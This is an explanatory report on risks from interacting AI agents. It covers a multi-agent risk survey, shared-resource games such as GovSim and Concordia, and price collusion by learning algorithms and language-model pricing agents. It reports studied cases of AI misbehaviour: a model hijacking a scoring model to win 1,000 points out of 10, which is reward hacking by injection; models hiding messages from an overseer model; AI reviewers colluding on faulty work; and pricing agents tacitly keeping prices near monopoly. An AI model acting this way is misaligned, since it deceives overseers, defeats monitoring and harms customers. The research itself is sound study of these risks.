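When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the survey, it acknowledged that most of the dynamics described there had not yet emerged, so a lab could have argued in 2025 that the danger was still mostly in the future. The lack of research is harder to defend for safety methods in which one AI system checks another or argues against it. These methods fail if the two systems cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether they would.

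### Two questions and three failures

The survey sorts failures by the same two questions as the talk, but starts with whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people don't want cooperation, any cooperation is collusion, whatever the agents' goals. If they do, agents with identical goals can miscoordinate, and agents whose goals only partly agree can end up in conflict.

Goals are "identical" here only if the agents want the same outcome. Members of a team that wins or loses together have identical goals, but two agents competing for the same prize do not, because each wants a different winner. People rarely share goals so exactly, but AI agents can, most obviously when one principal assigns several of them to a single task. Hammond and colleagues also count cases that come close, as when two cars with different owners would both lose far more from a crash than either could gain by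 overtaking.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion more broadly than usual. The word normally means secret cooperation, at someone else's expense, between parties who ought to compete. They don't require intent, since it is hard to say what a simple trading program intends. They also include agents that had no reason to compete. For example, it would count as collusion if an AI reviewer approved another system's faulty work because both had the same undesirable goal.

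### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict and collusion. These factors depend little on the agents' goals.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another doesn't, and may gain by hiding it | A trading agent that learned to maximise profit also learned to distort a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
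| Network effects | A small change spreads through the connections between agents | One doctored image could pass harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits | An agent learned in training to manipulate others through a channel they shared |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to each other until events run out of control | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes on 6 May 2010; trading programs contributed, though later studies concluded that they did not cause the crash |
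| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they bind themselves to dangerous threats | The Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could not act |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Hypothetically, separate programs for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
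| Multi-agent security | Agents provide new ways to attack and new targets | A model writing film reviews tricked the model that scored them into awarding 1,000 points out of 10 |

Of the survey's 13 case studies, three cover historical events, seven cover other researchers' results and three are original experiments. Emergent agency is the only factor whose chapter has no case study. Hammond and colleagues knew of no advanced agents that had formed a collective agent posing an obvious risk, and they call their discussion of the subject speculative.

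Several risk factors become more serious if many agents run on the same few models. Such agents may share a security hole, or all sell at once because they interpret a signal in the same way. But similarity might also help them cooperate. In the data-sharing dilemma between two cars, an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the copy will make the same choice, so either both will share and get 1 or both will withhold and get 0. By this reasoning, which some decision theorists endorse, each should share. Two shops' pricing agents could use the same reasoning to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

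### Cars with different rules of the road

In one of the report's original experiments, language models must choose between left and right. The researchers trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions and answers about US driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another version on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to move left. GPT-4 wrote the training material and people reviewed it.

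In each run, two cars were on a simulated two-lane road with an emergency vehicle coming up behind them. GPT-4 Vision, a model that can interpret images, described the scene in words. Each driving model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed, without any previous experience of the other driver. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the cars made conflicting moves that blocked the emergency vehicle.

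The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The specialised pair did worse than cars that pick a side at random, even though each model mostly followed its training and would probably have passed a test on its own country's rules.

Hammond and colleagues warn that this simple set-up may not reflect real vehicles, which have complex sensors and continuous control. They also report no runs in which both models had learned the same country's rules, so the extra training itself might have caused some of the failures. The clash of rules is still the more likely explanation for most of them, because the specialised models often disagreed about which side to take.

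### News that passes through a chain of models

Another original experiment concerns network effects. Websites increasingly use language models to rewrite articles from elsewhere, and other sites may then rewrite the results. The researchers imitated such a chain with 100 BuzzFeed News articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly, following different style instructions, such as to be strictly factual or to write for teenagers. After every rewrite, a new instance of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers.

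The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Small losses at each step can produce a drop this large. If each rewrite preserved 94% of the remaining facts, the share after eight rewrites would be 0.96 × 0.94⁸, or about 59%. After one rewrite it would still be 90%, which a tester might well accept.

The experiment is better evidence of lost information than of spreading falsehoods, because a version for teenagers can prevent a correct answer whether it leaves out a detail or gets it wrong. The case study's title also mentions bias, but the questions covered only facts. For bias, Hammond and colleagues rely on a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who found that chains of rewriting can reinforce gender stereotypes. The case study also did not include human editors for comparison, and they too lose facts when they rewrite each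 other's work.

### Would more capable agents fail less often?

GPT-3.5 was already an old model by February 2025, so these results don't show whether such failures will disappear as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to miscoordinate less, but they warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

If two agents want exactly the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the other can adapt, because neither has a reason to mislead the other or ignore the plan. Better communication should therefore prevent most miscoordination, but it will help less when agents have no time to talk, must keep information private or don't realise that they need to agree on anything. The driving test is close to these exceptions, because the cars needed a quick way to discover that they followed different rules. Without it, even a cleverer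 driver might have chosen the wrong side.

Conflict is harder to remove because it comes from differences in the agents' goals. Suppose a seller's agent offers an item that its principal has no use for. The buyer's principal values it at either 40 or 100, with equal probability, and only the buyer's agent knows which. Asking for 40 always produces a sale and earns 40, while asking for 100 produces a sale half the time and earns 50 on average, so the seller's agent asks for 100. When the buyer's principal values the item at only 40, there is no sale, although any price between 0 and 40 would have benefited both principals.

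As in Fearon's example of private information, announcing the truth doesn't help, because the buyer's agent would also gain by lying. Making both agents more intelligent doesn't change that. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default. People may also adopt more capable agents to gain an advantage over their rivals, which could make conflicts faster and larger.

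However, some new abilities would help. Advanced systems might find compromises that people had missed, or check that each side was keeping an agreement. If the buyer's agent could prove that the value was 40, the sale could go ahead. The effect of capability on conflict therefore depends on which abilities improve, since skill at bluffing could make a deal less likely.

The survey offers little evidence that greater capability makes conflict worse. Hammond and colleagues cite a shared-resource benchmark in which even the most advanced models used up the resource in nearly half of the runs, but this result shows only that the problem persists in those models.

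The report has somewhat better evidence on collusion. Motwani and colleagues had one model hide a message to another in innocent-looking text, while an equally capable model watched for hidden messages. GPT-2 never succeeded, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%. The more advanced models did better even though they faced better overseers. But the researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the results measure ability and don't show whether models would choose to collude. Collusion also doesn't seem to require much intelligence, since margins rose at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing algorithms far simpler than a modern language model.

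### Problems with the categories

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one party and worse for none. This includes wars, failed sales, and the result of Stastny and colleagues' concert game when the players go to different concerts. One of the survey's examples of selfish behaviour is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that people often use the word "conflict" more narrowly. The broad definition is useful because the same remedies, such as credible promises, can help in very different cases. But when researchers find conflict in this sense in an experiment, the harm could be almost any size.

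The definition also leaves out some extortion that most people would call conflict. Suppose an agent threatens to destroy property worth 100 to another agent's principal unless it receives 90, and the victim pays. No other outcome would be better for the victim without being worse for the extortionist, so under the definition no conflict has occurred. Hammond and colleagues list extortion as an instance of conflict, but their definition includes it only when someone carries out the threat or the dispute wastes resources in another way.

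Some of the risk factors also apply to single systems. Hammond and colleagues tried to exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, but the news experiment is hard to reconcile with this rule. GPT-3.5 did all the rewriting, and one program that rewrote its own text eight times would presumably have lost facts the same way. A real chain of publishers differs in that no one sees the whole process or is responsible for it.

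The film-review experiment is another borderline case. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, on 120 invented documents which mentioned that certain phrases can hijack a language model. They asked it for reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. In about 4% of cases where the setup implied that another model would do the scoring, it used such a phrase and obtained a score of 1,000, but it never used one when the setup implied a human scorer. The attack requires a second model as its target, but it is also an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing its task properly. Researchers were already listing reward hacking as a single-agent problem in 2016.

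Hammond and colleagues can reply that they also include risks that are merely much harder to handle with several agents. They also say that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist for people designing tests than as a way to sort risks into separate groups and count them.

The survey is also mainly technical, because that is where its authors' expertise lies, and it concentrates on advanced agents. It does not study how to align a single agent with its principal, and it leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness and more widely shared gains. Anyone deciding whether to use a group of agents would need to weigh those benefits and compare the group's risks with those of the single agent or the people it would replace. Not all the authors endorsed every claim.

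### From the survey to a governance memo

Hammond and colleagues want developers and governments to test how agents behave together, including with partners that are hostile or very different from them. They say companies whose agents will meet in the real world may need to test them jointly, but that commercial secrecy could prevent this. Researchers still have to work out which chains of events the tests should look for. Legal liability is also unclear, since neither the developer nor the user of an agent may be liable for harm that neither could reasonably have expected. When several agents contribute to the harm, responsibility must also be divided.

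In 2026 the foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop on these questions in Paris, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), a notice for a later seminar. A memo followed. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, an announcement of 2 September 2026, Marta Bieńkiewicz listed its five areas for action:

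- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs and keep registers of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** build tests and closed environments in which agents deal with other systems, and look for conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously, with automatic containment that can respond as fast as they act.
- **Report:** identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
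- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

The 2025 survey recommended agent IDs, multi-agent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. Automatic containment has a precedent in stock exchanges, which can halt trading when prices move too sharply. Hammond and colleagues also describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

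A harmful interaction may not look like one product's failure, which complicates reporting. In the driving test, each model mostly followed the rules it had learned, so the maker of either car might not have seen its product as the cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) discusses this problem in relation to the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 73 of the act cover the duty of AI providers and deployers to report serious incidents in high-risk settings, such as critical infrastructure.

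At its seminar on 10 September 2026, the foundation was still asking who should carry out the five actions. Australia's government had commissioned work on a similar question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents a framework by the Gradient Institute for agents that interact across organisations. It sets out selected risks, the controls that could reduce them and who could act. Neither the memo nor the framework requires a lab to test its agents alongside another company's.

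## Tests of language-model agents that share a resource

University researchers had begun to test groups of language-model agents before the 2025 survey called for such tests. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti, Jin and colleagues at universities and a Max Planck institute, introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which others have often reused. The Cooperative AI Foundation partly funded the work. GovSim puts several copies of one model in a social dilemma in which they share a resource that grows back unless they take too much.

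### The fishing game

Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces them, and the agents then talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. Because the first conversation comes after the first catch, the agents choose that catch without an agreement.

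If each agent catches 10 tons, together they take 50, the other 50 double, and the lake is full again. If they repeat this every month, each has 120 tons after a year. *Kant-Q* (2026) computes the best shared strategy in a simplified copy of the game and also arrives at 10 tons a month per agent.

Now suppose each agent wants 11 tons.

| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
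|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is 10 tons short of full after one month, 30 after two and 70 after three. In month 4 the agents try to catch 55 tons, but only 30 are left. Each agent ends up with 39 tons on average, less than a third of what it could have had. One extra ton each a month does this much damage because caught fish can't breed.

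A single agent can still gain by overfishing. If one takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80 tons. To fill it again, the group must catch 30 tons the next month instead of 50. If the agents share that cut equally, each catches 4 tons less, so the greedy agent ends up 6 tons ahead over the two months and the others 4 tons behind. The game has no fines, so the others can only argue with the greedy agent or take more themselves.

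GovSim has two more scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each five times in each of three scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, and its agents kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Most of the other models used up the resource within the first two months. Emptying the lake at once gives each agent 20 tons on average, so these groups did badly even for agents that cared only about their own catch.

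Piatti and colleagues think the models failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions. They asked each model separately, outside the game, to choose a catch, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Groups made up of models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the game. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't establish which skill helped the groups last.

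The researchers also stopped the agents from talking to each other, using the four models that had succeeded in more than 10% of runs, and report that overuse rose by 22% (their introduction gives 21%). Their measure of overuse is crude, because the published formula counts overuse only when one agent's catch exceeds what the whole group could sustainably take. The agents that took 11 tons in the example never exceeded that limit, so a run could destroy the lake and still count as having no overuse. Talking seems to have prevented some very large catches, but it's unclear from this figure how often it saved the lake.

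Piatti and colleagues also tested "universalization", the habit of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this addition, groups lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

That sentence directed the agents' attention to what everyone was doing and gave them the result of a calculation they had been getting wrong. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study of coordination that uses GovSim, omits the sentence because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves. The improvement is better evidence that the models needed help with the calculation than that moral reasoning made them cooperate.

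Cooperation was also fragile once it had started. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Replications and newer models

A team at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run. This is consistent with the 53.3% from 2024, which combines fishing with two harder scenarios. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run, but lasted all 12 months when given the universalization sentence.

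Agents can keep a lake's fish stock from collapsing and still catch much less than the lake could supply. The GPT-4o agents in Amsterdam caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each, while the GPT-4-turbo agents caught all 120.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), by a researcher at Meta, reports the most recent scores for individual models. Rehm added a rule to the fishing game that an agent drops out for good if it can't get 7 tons a month from its catch or its savings. The five agents together need 35 tons, and a full lake can supply 50. Each model played five runs.

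| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Runs in which, in addition, nobody starved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral Large 3 would have had a perfect score on the original measure because its groups never caught more than the lake could replace. Yet on average fewer than two of the five agents were left at the end, even though the lake could have fed all five. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, with an average catch of exactly 7 tons per agent per month. When Rehm made the lake shrink gradually to 65 tons, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups failed every time. Nearly all the other models' groups failed too, and agents got through the year without starvation in only 2 of 40 runs.

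So the 2024 result no longer describes what good models can do in the plain fishing game, although some newer models still fail. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released well after GPT-4o, lasted 2.6 months on average. Each model had only five runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The table also omits the most capable models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by September 2026, so it doesn't show how those would do.

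Limited money and computing power partly explain such gaps. Curvo and colleagues paid for access to commercial models themselves and left out Anthropic's because of the price. Rehm recommends that future researchers use a different simulation because GovSim takes so much computing power. A frontier lab testing its own models would have much less trouble with either.

Other researchers have changed the rules to make the game harder or to see what helps the agents cooperate. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, multiplied the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling it. In a 100-ton lake, a catch of 50 tons, which was safe under the old rule, would leave an average of 87.5 tons for the next month. Their agents could elect a leader who proposed a policy for the group, and elections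 made the groups last 128.6% longer on average. One of the study's authors works at Google DeepMind.

Rehm's agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down.

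*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested six models in a similar game, with power divided equally or unequally among the agents. Only OpenAI's o4-mini failed when power was equal. But an agent with more power than the others could ruin the resource by taking too much, however well the others reasoned.

### The Concordia contest

In most GovSim runs, each agent deals only with copies of itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind organised a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference to find agents that could cooperate with strangers, and 25 teams submitted agents. Researchers at several universities, including MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge, helped run and analyse the contest. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) published the analysis as *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

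Each team wrote a scaffold rather than training a model. A scaffold is code around a language model that might store memories, do arithmetic or reorganise information before passing it to the model. All the scaffolds used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, which kept the contest affordable and stopped richer teams from winning by using a better model.

The agents met in Concordia, a text-based simulation in which a "game master", itself a language model, reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens. There were five kinds of situation:

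- Friends choose which pub to visit, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, everyone's wages rise, but each worker loses pay by striking.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality-show contestants play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and talk before they choose.

Teams could practise on public versions of these situations. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 versions that the teams had not seen, with unfamiliar partners. In a "visitor" test, an entrant's agent joined a group made up mostly of other agents and had to fit in with their habits. A "resident" test measured whether a majority made up of copies of the entrant's agent would keep cooperating when outsiders joined. Some partners cooperated with everybody, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if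 others did. A few groups offered no real chance to cooperate, so an agent that trusted everyone could lose. Finally, the best entrants played against one another.

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They also put each score on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in that situation, to 1, the best. The average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent".

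Before the contest, the organisers labelled each situation with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations where they had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow a convention or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. This result is slightly awkward for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is wary of skills that also help an agent to deceive.

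The low scores may not reflect a general limit of language models. Several participants reported that their agents did much better in practice than in the final tests, and Smith and colleagues accept that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the practice situations. Gemma also sometimes produced text that had little to do with the game. The contest tested scaffolds on one small model from 2024, so its method of testing agents with strangers will probably stay useful longer than its scores.

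### From simulated games to deployed agents

Companies sometimes run many copies of one model, so a group of identical agents can be realistic. But an agent on the open internet will also meet agents built on other models, and Curvo and colleagues found that one such partner can change the result. Groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents had lasted 12 months. When GPT-4o-mini replaced one of the five, the group lasted 3.7 months on average. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with the same partner lasted the full year. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 had done almost equally well with their own copies, and those runs gave no sign of which could cope with a careless partner. *Social Priors* (2026) follows this up by replacing one member of a five-agent group with a model trained to be more or less sociable.

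The wording of a game can matter as much as the partners. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game as a mathematically equivalent one in which agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house. Nearly all the models succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini and other small ones that had emptied the lake almost at once. The agents discussed taking turns, which they had never done when fishing. Perhaps they had learned from their training text that people share household chores. A model's score in the fishing game was a poor predictor of how it would handle the same problem described differently.

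Even formatting can have a large effect. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, describing each player's character in the same terms but formatting the description as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, and another model's by only 1. They conclude that researchers should test how far a result holds under such changes before drawing conclusions from it, with more testing for causal claims than for exploratory work, and the most for policy recommendations.

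Ye and colleagues are mainly worried about simulations that stand in for human societies. But a swing of 76 points matters in itself to someone who wants to know how AI agents behave, because deployed agents will receive prompts in every kind of format. A single cooperation score can't describe a model that varies this much. Nor can a single figure describe Rehm's votes, in which a law that removed one member passed 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the victim, but 54.7% when the removal would come later and the ballot named no one.

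Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are much simpler than real shared resources. They argue that simple rules make it easier to study what helps cooperation, and that free conversation already makes GovSim more realistic than the usual games in economics experiments. They also pointed out in 2024 that the models were struggling even with these simple versions, but that argument is weaker now that several models manage the fishing game well. They built GovSim so that others could add to it, and later versions have added random growth, elections and laws, which supports that part of their defence. Smith and colleagues defend using a single model as the fairest way to compare scaffolds, but accept that future tests need a wider range of situations.

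Neither reply fully addresses the differences between a game and a deployed system. GovSim's agents know how fast the fish population grows, learn what everyone caught, and have no task other than managing the lake. A deployed agent may not even know that it is sharing a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) comes closer to deployment conditions by testing four agents that share an energy reserve. Each has to keep its own electricity running, and none is told to protect the reserve. It also notes that the same problem could arise with computing capacity or online services that limit requests. The job queue that Claude agents overloaded in Anthropic's 2026 tests is one such resource. An engineer could protect the queue by giving each agent a quota, a remedy unavailable to the fishing agents, but would first have to notice that agents behaving reasonably on their own could overload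 it together.

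## Price collusion by pricing algorithms and language models

Cooperation among the fishing agents makes everyone in the game better off, but cooperation among sellers on prices harms their customers. AI agents can also collude in other ways, such as by approving each other's faulty work, but the evidence on pricing goes back furthest. Economists had a theory of price collusion long before language models existed.

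### When a high price can last

Suppose two shops sell the same drink, which costs each of them 1. A hundred customers a day will pay up to 2, and they buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If both shops charge 2, they split the customers and earn 50 each. But a shop that cuts its price to 1.99 gets all the customers and earns 99. The other shop can then charge 1.98, and so on until the price is close to 1 and neither earns much. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which two sellers with equal costs are enough to bring the price down to cost.

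A high price can last if the sellers meet again and again. Suppose each of n sellers charges the high price as long as everyone else does, and goes down to cost for good after anyone cuts. Let M be the total profit per period at the high price, so each seller's share is M/n. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned in the next period, so that a seller with δ = 0.9 would accept 0.90 now in place of 1 next period. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

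M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts slightly gets almost the whole of M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. In the example with two shops, if δ is 0.6, keeping the price high is worth 50 / 0.4 = 125 to each shop, more than the 100 from undercutting. With eight shops and the same δ, each earns only 12.5 a day, so keeping it high is worth about 31. Undercutting still brings in 100, so the high price does not last.

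Ordinary businesses are patient enough to meet these thresholds. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller values next month's profit at about 0.99 of this month's. Most markets still have competition because meeting the thresholds means only that a high price can last once every seller expects it to. Sellers first have to settle on a price and then notice when one of them cuts it. New sellers may also enter the market. Software that reads rivals' prices and responds within minutes makes price cuts much easier to notice.

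### Tacit and explicit collusion

Sellers can settle on a price by talking about it or by watching each other. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) calls collusion explicit if the sellers use a side channel, such as private messages, and tacit if they use only information that is public in the market.

Competition law in the United States and Europe mainly prohibits agreements. A court can order rivals to stop discussing prices, and their messages are evidence of those discussions. Tacit collusion leaves no such evidence, and it is hard to say what a court should forbid. Every competitive seller watches its rivals' prices and responds to them, so an order to stop would make no sense. If two shops keep their prices at 2 because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, they may have broken no law, although their customers pay as much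 as they would to a cartel.

Pricing software makes this gap in the law more important. A company's managers may not know that their software has learned to keep prices high, in which case they have not agreed to anything. Prosecutors have begun to object to this excuse. Daniel Glad, a criminal antitrust enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

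### Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

The best-known evidence that software can collude without instructions comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices that everyone charged before. After each period the algorithm updates one entry:

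new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns. At first it often tries prices at random, and later it mostly chooses the price with the highest estimate. It starts without knowing how demand works or what its rivals will do, and it can't send them messages.

The products differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival still keeps some customers, and the competitive price is above cost. With two sellers, a cost of 1 and the standard settings, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47. Each seller then earns 22.3 per period if the market is scaled to 100 customers. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn 33.7 from each. If one seller charges the monopoly price, the other can earn 41.2 for one period by cutting its price to about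 1.66. If both sellers charge the competitive price in every later period, the cut is profitable overall only if δ is below about 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. In the example above, the profit gain is (profit − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), so an average profit of 28 scores 0.5. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, even when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand. Calvano and colleagues also varied the number of sellers and added several kinds of uncertainty.

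High prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because an algorithm might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The algorithms' response to a price cut is stronger evidence. They punished it with low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones. This punishment is milder than the permanent one in the derivation above, but it works the same way, by making a price cut unprofitable.

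### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour suddenly changed. About 30% of stations changed on more than one measure within four weeks, most of them in mid-2017.

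A station might buy the software because of local conditions that also affect its profits, such as a new competitor. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at the headquarters of a station's company to predict adoption at the station, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions near any one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. A margin is the difference between the retail and the wholesale price, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would have become about 10 cents. The study went through further versions before the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2024, so the pattern is safer to rely on than the exact percentage.

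In the 2021 version, Assad and colleagues report that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors, and that a station did not gain if its rival had not adopted. Weaker competition explains both results better than improved demand prediction or reduced waste, which should have raised margins at the other stations too.

The study doesn't show how competition weakened. The programs might have learned to punish price cuts, as in Calvano's simulation. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, also discusses collusion among customers of the same software supplier. The supplier could link rivals even if they had no contact with each other. Clark and Ershov conclude only that the software may have softened competition.

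### Language models that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put language models into the market that Calvano had used. A separate copy of GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms. In every period, each copy received its production cost, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. It wasn't told that its rival was a computer, and it couldn't send messages. Its instructions, written in everyday language, told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't suggest how.

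Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions, both of which told the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky options for gathering data and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods each time, and measured the last 50 periods.

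Prices were above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions, but they were much higher with the first, and the firms' total profit was close to a monopolist's. The sentence about lower prices in the second version gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version consistently said yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more. The difference in price therefore came from what the instructions emphasised, and a test of the model's knowledge of markets would not have detected it.

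Fish and colleagues then tried to find out why the agents kept prices up. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset each run to an early period and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price was higher by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. They also erased the agent's other notes, which may account for part of each change but can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

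The agents' behaviour also resembled reward and punishment. If a rival's price was higher by 1 in one period, an agent with the first version of the instructions charged about 0.10 more in the next, other things being equal. An agent with the second version charged only about 0.02 more. These responses are small, but they were larger and lasted longer in the group with higher prices, as the theory predicts.

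In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings for GPT-4, now an old model, also hold for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. They found the same results with random noise, differences in demand and pairs of different pricing agents, and similar behaviour in auctions.

Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it wouldn't. Two careful, competing shopkeepers who want to obey the law might both accept that answer. They could then use the model in good faith and still end up with prices near the monopoly level.

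*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* reports that tacit collusion can become stable when developers optimise the prompts. A company that revises its prompts and keeps whichever wording earns the most might therefore select for collusion without intending to. How easily this would happen depends on whether a firm gains by changing its prompt while its rival keeps the old one. The main experiment by Fish and colleagues didn't test this, because both firms always had the same version of the prompt.

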